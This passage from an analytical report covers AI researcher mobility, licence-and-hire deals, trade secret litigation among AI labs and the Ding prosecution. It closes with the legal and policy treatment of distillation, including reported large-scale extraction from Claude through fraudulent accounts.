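The leaders also keep the people they hire. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind hired about 12 for each departure in early 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its restrictions in Britain may have delayed some departures, but they did not stop researchers from leaving. Since 2022 DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, which both started much smaller.

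Money explains part of this, because OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise a great deal in value when the companies went public. Some current and former DeepMind staff also told Nolan about low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers suspected that DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing had made it less appealing. The timing is consistent with that, but the figures can't separate this cause from the others.

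Hiring in Europe has become less concentrated. DeepMind made 49% of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but its share fell to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral gained the most share. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

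So free movement seems to do more to keep followers close than to add new companies at the frontier. A researcher who joins a trailing company spreads knowledge and probably shrinks the lag, but a move from Google to Anthropic passes knowledge between leaders and may leave everybody else further behind. Anthropic is still the clearest case of researchers leaving to build a company that reached the frontier. Start-ups like Silver's are too recent to judge, but they show that a famous researcher can raise enough money to try.

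### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

Since 2024, large companies have also hired groups of researchers from start-ups. In the usual deal, the large company buys a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's technology and hires its founders and leading staff, while the start-up continues with its remaining employees.

Even in California, a company that recruits most of a rival's research team risks a suit over the confidential information the team brings along. A licence from the rival solves this problem by letting the staff keep using what they built. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $620 million for such a licence and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

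| Start-up | Buyer and date | Reported price | Who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | Turned to AI for businesses |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | More than $2 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbots but stopped building its own large models |
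| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff | Cognition, another start-up, bought it days later |

The prices cover more than hiring, since much of the money went to the start-ups' investors and other shareholders.

The Inflection deal most plainly reduced the number of companies competing near the frontier. Less than two weeks earlier, Inflection had released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Character.AI also stopped training its own large models. Windsurf mainly made programming tools, and OpenAI had planned to buy it for about $3 billion before Google made its own deal, so a large company would probably have ended up with the team anyway.

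The structure also helps the buyer with merger law. US companies must normally report a large acquisition to the government and wait before completing it, but a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally does not trigger those requirements. The FTC reportedly opened an investigation into the Inflection deal, and the Justice Department reportedly looked at Character.AI, but neither agency appears to have sued. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid review.

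Britain's CMA took a broader view of its powers. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired a business by taking on Inflection's team and know-how, so the deal counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also thought the deal amounted to a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for the Commission to review it without a request from member states. The states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests after the EU's top court limited such referrals in another case.

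Merger review can miss the harm in deals like these because authorities look at how much competition the start-up provides at the time. A start-up that trains a good model but has few customers will look unimportant, even if it is one of a handful of companies that could have reached the frontier. But investors fund such start-ups partly because a large company might pay for them later, so fewer might get started if regulators blocked every deal.

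A company that hires a team through a licensing deal may not keep it for long. California lets the buyer of a business bind the seller with a non-compete, but Google licensed Character.AI's technology without buying the company, so it probably could not use that exception against Shazeer. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal.

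## Trade secret suits over departing employees

A California lab cannot make a researcher such as Shazeer wait before joining a rival, but it can sue if the researcher takes its trade secrets. Most such suits rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a similar state law, or both.

### What the former employer must prove

The plaintiff has to identify the secret more specifically than "our training methods." California requires a reasonably specific description before the plaintiff can begin discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over internal records. Otherwise a company could sue first, then look through the rival's files and claim what it found there as its secrets.

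The plaintiff must also show that the information is valuable because it is secret and that it took reasonable steps to protect it. Confidentiality agreements and limited access are evidence of such steps. Sharing documents widely or letting staff keep them on personal devices weakens the claim, according to a lawyers' checklist in IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name*.

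Finally, the plaintiff must prove misappropriation. An employee commits it by copying the secret without permission, passing it on, or using it in the new job. The new employer is separately liable if it acquired or used the secret when it knew, or had reason to know, that somebody had obtained it improperly. Some courts also hold a company responsible for what an employee does with a stolen secret as part of the job. Merely hiring from a competitor is lawful, as Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, told Ars Technica.

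Evidence against the employee is much easier to collect than evidence against the new employer. The old employer's computers may record every file the employee copied before leaving, but they hold no record of what happened afterwards at the rival.

### An intuition, a remembered number and a copied file

Suppose an engineer moves from Lab A to Lab B. After years of training models, the engineer can often tell within the first few hours that a run will fail. The engineer also remembers that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, should fall to 7% of its peak by the middle of the run. Lab A spent $20 million on 40 experiments to learn this. Finally, the engineer has a copy of the file that records all 40 experiments.

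| What the engineer takes | Does trade secret law protect it? | What Lab A could show a judge |
|---|---|---|
| A feel for which runs will fail | No, it is general skill | Nothing |
| The 7% setting, from memory | Yes, if it is valuable and Lab A kept it secret | Very little before discovery |
| The file of experiments | Yes, on the same conditions | Download records, and perhaps the file itself |

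US courts generally treat a memorised secret like a written one, so the engineer could not defend using the 7% figure by saying nobody copied anything. Lab A's difficulty would be proving that Lab B got the figure from the engineer. If Lab B's records showed it trying 3%, 5% and 10% before settling near 7%, it probably found the setting independently, which is lawful. If it went straight to 7% in the engineer's first week, a jury might well suspect that the figure came from the engineer.

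Former employers in California have won their clearest victories in cases where departing employees copied files. In *Mattson v. Applied Materials* (2023), an engineer emailed confidential documents to himself before leaving and gave false answers in two exit interviews. An appeals court upheld an order against both the engineer and his new employer. In *Applied Medical v. Jarrells* (2024), a departing employee gathered files in a folder called "Good Stuff", copied them to a computer at his new company and erased his old laptop. The jury held him and the new company liable.

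### Why California rejects inevitable disclosure

Some employers argue that they don't need evidence of copying, because the new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot avoid using the old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this argument inevitable disclosure.

In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept William Redmond, a former PepsiCo manager, out of a job at Quaker for about five months. Redmond knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, and Quaker made the rival drink Gatorade. The judges relied on what he knew and on his lack of candour about the move. By the same reasoning, a lab could keep the head of its training team out of the equivalent job at a rival because that person knew its current training recipe.

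A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a case about a sales executive who moved between lock makers. The court objected that the doctrine would give the former employer "an injunction restricting employment". California does not enforce non-competes that employees have signed, so it would be odd for a judge to impose one on an employee who never signed.

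Employers have tried to bring the inevitable disclosure doctrine back under other names. In *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), the plaintiff could not identify anything its former vice president had misappropriated. It instead offered a clinical psychologist's testimony that he could not do his new job without drawing on FormFactor's information. The judge excluded the testimony because it was not evidence of anything he had done.

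The federal act's position is similar to California's. A judge may act against threatened misappropriation but may not bar a person from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must be based on more than what the person knows. Illinois and some other states still allow claims based on inevitable disclosure.

*Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018), by Andrea Contigiani, David Hsu and Iwan Barankay, compared inventors in states whose courts adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with inventors elsewhere. It found that adoption reduced innovation, as measured by patents. The results fitted better with inventors having less reason to impress other employers once it became harder to leave than with ideas moving less between companies. Some of the fall also seemed to come from companies replacing patents with secrecy.

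### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information to OpenAI, including source code for xAI's chatbot, Grok. The best-known was Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI had already sued separately. xAI also made allegations about a senior finance executive and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture. OpenAI moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets.

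Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco agreed in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. She thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

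Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, which OpenAI called an attempt to "bully" former employees. Lin refused in March on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before it sued, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file it again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in the presentation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). xAI also had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed secrets. In her view, xAI was treating an ordinary question about a candidate's past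 work as an invitation to reveal secrets. xAI gave notice of appeal in July.

Lin's rule protects ordinary hiring, since nearly every interviewer asks what a candidate worked on, but it also makes some good cases hard to plead. The best evidence of what OpenAI learned would be in OpenAI's records, and xAI, like a patent owner, could not demand them before alleging enough facts to avoid dismissal. Suing the engineer gives xAI another way to seek them, because a party to a lawsuit can subpoena relevant records from companies outside it.

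Even with those records, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, this is likely to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. As in a patent case, the plaintiff could not tell from the finished model whether its secrets had been used, and would have to search the rival's code, experiment logs and internal messages for its own work. That work might be easy to recognise if the code was copied, but not if an idea was rewritten in new code.

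### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has got further with a suit about hardware. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, one of whom is now OpenAI's hardware chief. Apple alleges that they conspired to extract confidential information about its product designs, manufacturing, testing and suppliers to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

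OpenAI denies all this and has asked Judge Edward Davila to dismiss the case. It says it has "no need or desire for Apple's trade secrets" and that Apple is portraying ordinary job interviews as theft to stop people from leaving.

On 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information before any trial. But he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store containing its secrets a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer replied that it would inspect only a few people's devices, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400.

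Hours before that hearing, OpenAI had made a similar accusation. It said that an employee who had come from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, including some with images of an unreleased OpenAI device. It said this person had also presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps countersue. Apple said it had found no evidence for the claims and that OpenAI was trying to distract the court.

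OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Such an agreement is not an admission that OpenAI has the secrets. In late October, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruiting and its employees' devices and tools (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

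The case has little direct bearing on frontier models, because the alleged secrets concern devices, but it shows what a trade secret suit can achieve in California within four months. Without winning a trial, Apple has obtained OpenAI's documents and a promise that covers much of what an injunction would. The suit has not prevented anyone from working at OpenAI, which has hired hundreds of Apple's employees.

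### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime. The main criminal case about AI is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives the prosecution's account.

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other companies' chips, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models. During this period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He promised investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He moved the material to his own computer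 in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The department called the espionage verdicts the first in a case about AI. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

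In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese state when he took the files. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

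On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Chhabria also ordered Ding to repay more than $189,000 and fined him $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500. Ding is appealing.

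In October the US State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, the company Ding founded, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions law requires no link to a foreign government, so Chhabria's ruling did not prevent the sanctions.

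Ding took the kind of knowledge that lagging developers would find expensive to recreate. But stealing a trade secret is a crime even if no one uses it, so his conviction does not show that the material helped a rival catch up.

### Non-competes by another name, or a remedy for theft

Employers who cannot use non-competes have a reason to stretch trade secret law to stop former employees from competing. In *FLIR Systems v. Parrish* (2009), FLIR sued two former officers who planned a competing business. They had no funding, staff, product or customers, and FLIR feared only that they would use what they knew. Its chief executive testified that "we can't tolerate a direct competitive threat". A California appeals court upheld an order for FLIR to pay the defendants' legal fees of about $1.64 million.

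IPWatchdog puts xAI's suit in the same tradition and suggests asking whether a case would still exist if everyone accepted that the employee was free to compete. FLIR's would not, but Google's complaint about Ding would, because he had its files.

The opposite view is that a company that cannot use non-competes needs an effective remedy when someone takes its files. Trade secret law provides one while leaving people free to change jobs. Without it, a lab would probably divide its research among small teams and show each engineer less of it. That would slow the lab down, and its engineers would have less to teach their next employer.

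California's published cases suggest that judges usually distinguish theft from mere competition, and the xAI and Apple cases fit that pattern so far. However, defendants have to hire lawyers before a judge makes that distinction. Published cases also leave out start-ups that withdrew a job offer after receiving a threatening letter, so nobody knows how often that happens. The amount of hiring between the largest companies suggests that the threat of a suit does not deter them much, but smaller companies have more to fear.

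### Who can afford to sue and be sued

In July 2026, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal expenses (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). The case never got beyond arguments about the complaint, and discovery and a trial would have cost OpenAI far more.

A $1 million defence would use up a fifth of the cash of a start-up with $5 million in the bank, but less than a thousandth of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised.

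Large companies can also spread the risk over many hires. Suppose that each hire from a leading lab carries a 5% chance of a suit that costs $1 million to defend. The average cost is $50,000 per hire, which is small compared with a top researcher's pay. A company making 200 such hires could expect about ten suits and set aside $10 million. A start-up making one hire will probably pay nothing, but if it is sued, it may run out of money before it can win. A suit could also scare off investors.

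A defendant that wins may not recover its legal fees. In California, it can do so only if the claim was baseless and the plaintiff brought it in bad faith. Plaintiffs who sue on mere suspicion therefore do not always have to pay the defendant's fees, although IPWatchdog warns that they "do not merely lose. They pay". It cites three published fee awards, including the one against FLIR and one of $484,943 against the electrical contractor SASCO. Even a defendant that recovers its fees has to pay its lawyers long before the award arrives.

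Small companies are also at a disadvantage as plaintiffs. If an engineer takes a start-up's files to a leading lab, the start-up must pay for a forensic investigation before it sues, then prove that the lab, which has far more lawyers, used the files. If the start-up has hired from that lab, it may also face a counterclaim, much as a patent owner risks a countersuit.

The employee is often the easiest party to sue and the one with the least money. Lin's February ruling left xAI free to pursue individual engineers even though xAI had no case against OpenAI. A rich lab can offer to pay a new hire's legal bills, while a start-up often cannot, so a researcher who expects a former employer to sue has a reason to choose the rich lab.

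## Distillation: when learning from a rival's model breaks the law

A start-up that cannot afford to hire from a leading lab can still learn from the lab's model. It can open an account, ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. Whether this is lawful depends mostly on how the start-up got the answers.

### From a teacher's probabilities to a teacher's answers

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean named distillation in a 2015 paper written at Google. They wanted to transfer the skill of a large, slow network, the teacher, to a small student network that would need little computation to run.

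Suppose the teacher looks at a picture and gives a 90% chance that it shows a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car. A human label would say only "dog". The teacher's numbers also tell the student that this dog looks far more like a wolf than a car, so the student learns more from each picture. Because the smaller numbers are often close to zero, the method first enlarges them, using a setting called the temperature, T:

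softened pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The student then trains to reproduce these softened numbers.

Companies that sell access to a language model seldom give customers its full probabilities, so most distillation now uses text. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the good ones. The term has also widened to cover other uses of a strong model. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, includes using a strong model to grade a weaker one's attempts at a problem, and *Adversarial Distillation* (CNAS, 2026), from a Washington think tank, includes using one to clean up training data.

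Distillation can involve small amounts of text. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

Distillation is common practice. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. OpenAI sells distillation tools. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the complaints about Chinese distillation, called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

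### Three customers

Suppose three companies use the same closed model. An insurer uses the model's answers to train a small model that sorts its own emails, which the provider's terms allow. A start-up, using its real name, trains a rival chatbot on the answers, which the terms forbid. A lab did the same, lost its account, and has now returned under false identities.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems, although OpenAI's terms have some exceptions. Under US law the position is roughly this:

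| Right | Insurer, within the terms | Start-up, in breach of them | Banned lab, under false identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Patent | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Trade secret | No claim | Unlikely | Arguable if it obtained hidden reasoning |
| Contract | No claim | Breach | Breach |
| Computer-access law | No claim | Generally no claim | Possible claim or prosecution |

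Copyright does not help a provider against rivals who distill its model. They never copy the model's code, which stays on the provider's servers, and the answers they collect are written by a machine, so they lack the human author that copyright requires.

Patents are also poorly suited to preventing distillation. A student model can learn to do what the teacher does without using any of the teacher's patented methods. Google patented the 2015 technique in 2019, but the main claim involves the teacher's scores for each possible class, which a developer working from text never sees. Sokhansanj notes that the leading labs have not alleged patent infringement.

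### Reverse engineering and 43 million insurance quotes

Reverse engineering means learning how a product works by studying it. US law treats it as a proper way to learn a trade secret, so an engineer who buys a rival's machine may take it apart. The Supreme Court accepted reverse engineering in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), and the federal trade secrets act now excludes it from the definition of improper means. Asking a model questions and studying the answers looks much the same. The answers are also hardly secret, because the provider sells them to anyone with an account.

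*Compulife v. Newman* comes closest to helping the labs. Compulife sold life insurance quotes from a database it had compiled, and let the public look up single quotes free on a website. Its competitors hired someone whose software collected more than 43 million quotes in a few days. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that although no single quote was a secret, taking so many might amount to misappropriating the database. In 2024 it upheld a finding against the competitors.

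Like the defendants in Compulife, a distiller uses software to collect far more than any ordinary customer could. But Compulife's quotes came from its database, and someone with enough of them could rebuild a large part of it. A model has no stored table of answers to rebuild, and its weights remain unknown however many answers a rival collects. Sokhansanj also notes that Compulife alleged that software code was copied, and concludes that a trade secret claim over distillation would very probably fail.

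That conclusion assumed that distillers had not obtained the full reasoning that leading models write out before answering, most of which developers conceal. This may no longer be true. Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers had the full reasoning, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that they did. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai) of obtaining it.

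If Anthropic is right, it has a stronger claim over the reasoning than over the answers, because it tries to keep the reasoning secret and its rivals evidently think it valuable. The rivals could reply that a model's reasoning about one customer's question is not really a business secret, and that Claude itself disclosed it. The *Compulife* argument about quantity fits the reasoning better than it fits ordinary answers. Courts have not yet decided the point.

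The EU's trade secrets directive allows people to reverse engineer a product they lawfully possess only if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it. If a provider's terms of service include a valid ban on reverse engineering, breaking that ban could therefore violate trade secret law as well as the contract.

### What the terms of service can do

The start-up has broken its contract, and the provider can close its account the same day. Winning damages is harder. The provider would have to show what it lost because the answers improved the start-up's chatbot, and neither side knows how much they improved it.

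The start-up might also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that stopped a customer from putting a telephone directory online, although copyright did not protect the listings. But in *Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York refused to enforce a lyrics website's ban on copying lyrics that the site did not own, because it regarded the contract claim as essentially a copyright claim. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco took a similar view of X's attempt to stop a company from collecting its users' posts. An AI lab that uses a contract to control answers it does not own could face the same objection.

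A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A buyer who never opened an account has not breached a contract with Anthropic by buying or using those records.

### Coming back after a ban

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. The start-up is in much the same position, because its account lets it ask the model questions and the act generally does not cover what it does with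 the answers.

The banned lab has no such entitlement. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a company collecting Facebook users' data with the users' permission did not violate the CFAA just by breaking Facebook's terms. The company did violate it by continuing after Facebook had sent a letter revoking permission and tried to block it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which another appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used other people's details to get protected records from a public state website.

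The banned lab could still argue that the provider gave it each new account. That argument is weak if the lab lied to get the accounts, and weaker if it used somebody else's password or payment card. CNAS thinks such conduct may also be wire fraud.

The CFAA, however, punishes unauthorized access, not the learning that follows. A plaintiff can recover the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing systems, and revenue lost while the service was interrupted, but not the value of what the rival's model learned. A judge can also order the defendant to stop the unauthorized access. Whether such an order could make the defendant delete a finished model is untested, and a company in Hangzhou with no American assets might ignore it.

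### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an exchange being one prompt and its answer. MiniMax accounted for about 79% of them, Moonshot for about 21% and DeepSeek for less than 1%. In June it told US lawmakers that Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare, and in September it published much larger figures:

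| Developer | February report | September report | September average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | 20,000 |
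| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have produced its whole February total in about four hours.

These counts are a loose guide to how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and displayed Claude's answers as their own. Some exchanges therefore served customers, and Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of them. Anthropic competes with all of these companies and has lobbied for action against them, but the US government has made similar accusations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun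 and Z.ai.

Chinese documents support the general picture but don't settle the accusations. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distilling American models had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Alibaba's researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because one expensive query to an American model can yield an example they can reuse many times.

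The papers openly describe using the models, but they do not show whether the researchers broke anyone's terms of use. Reuters notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

### How much distillation explains

The three US agencies called distillation "the core" of Chinese developers' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

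CNAS bases its argument on the quantity of data extracted. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Epoch AI estimated that the dataset of worked answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion. CNAS says that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, and the labs' shares were far from equal. If all exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's share was 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, while MiniMax's was 18 to 49 times as large as that dataset. The argument is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

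Sokhansanj thinks the same split makes it unclear how much distillation contributes, since DeepSeek made few exchanges yet has some of China's strongest models. He wants more research. DeepSeek's much larger numbers from July don't remove that doubt, because they came after it had released the models he was writing about. But February's count covers only the traffic that Anthropic detected, so it leaves out anything DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI or Google.

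CNAS's better argument is that the companies compete fiercely and would be foolish to spend so much on a method that did not work. Epoch AI has found that distillation improves models on particular benchmarks, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than its rivals collected. Neither result shows what a particular Chinese model gained from distillation.

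The most specific allegation concerns GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks in October. Anthropic says that Z.ai prepared this model by distilling another American lab's best model on hacking exercises, and used Claude mainly to grade the results. If so, distillation helped keep the cyber lag described earlier to six to seven months, though it is unknown how much longer the lag would otherwise have been.

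The overall lag gives little support to the view that distillation is the main force. The US agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024. Epoch AI found that the open-weight lag was about a month longer in early 2026 than its earlier average, so the lag did not shrink as distillation grew. Just Security puts the average lag of Chinese models at about seven months since 2023. However, many of the best early open-weight models were American, and Chinese developers have had far fewer chips than their rivals, so distillation may have stopped the lag from growing.

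Properly measuring the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models does not help much. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and scientific reasoning tests and less well on abstract puzzles, which might be because coding skill is easy to distil or because Chinese companies focus on skills that sell.

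Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. This may be a rough, accidental experiment: if Claude's answers matter a great deal, Chinese models trained since October should fall further behind. It is too soon to tell, and distillers can switch to another American model in the meantime.

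### Washington's response

In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He promised that the government would share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. Lawfare called this "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese labs.

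A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify and punish foreign companies that extract the capabilities of American models. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, sets out the main objections. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and can change at any time. It would also create a public list of offenders with little evidence required, so a company could be listed largely on a competitor's word. Critics want the bill to cover only systematic extraction that involves deliberate account fraud, and want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation.

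The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it to give American developers more time to make their models safe. In October, members of both parties introduced a milder bill that would have the US standards agency write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

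*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation. The Senate's draft defence budget bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or any model substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation, so an American start-up that distilled Kimi or Qwen could lose its military customers.

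An American company might still lawfully answer a blacklisted lab's questions over an API, because the Commerce Department does not treat the answers as a controlled export, according to CNAS. CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency and use sanctions powers to forbid this. US export rules do control the advanced chips a developer needs to use distilled data on a large scale, but they generally do not cover published research or openly released weights. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, days before companies had to comply.

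### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*). At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no commitments, a US official told Reuters. Beijing also encourages distillation at home, including through guidance in a January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing.

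Chinese law may be less favourable to distillers than the ministries suggest. Since October 2025, China's unfair competition statute has forbidden businesses to use fraud or get round technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. An American lab could argue that this covers its model's answers, though it would have to persuade a Chinese court.

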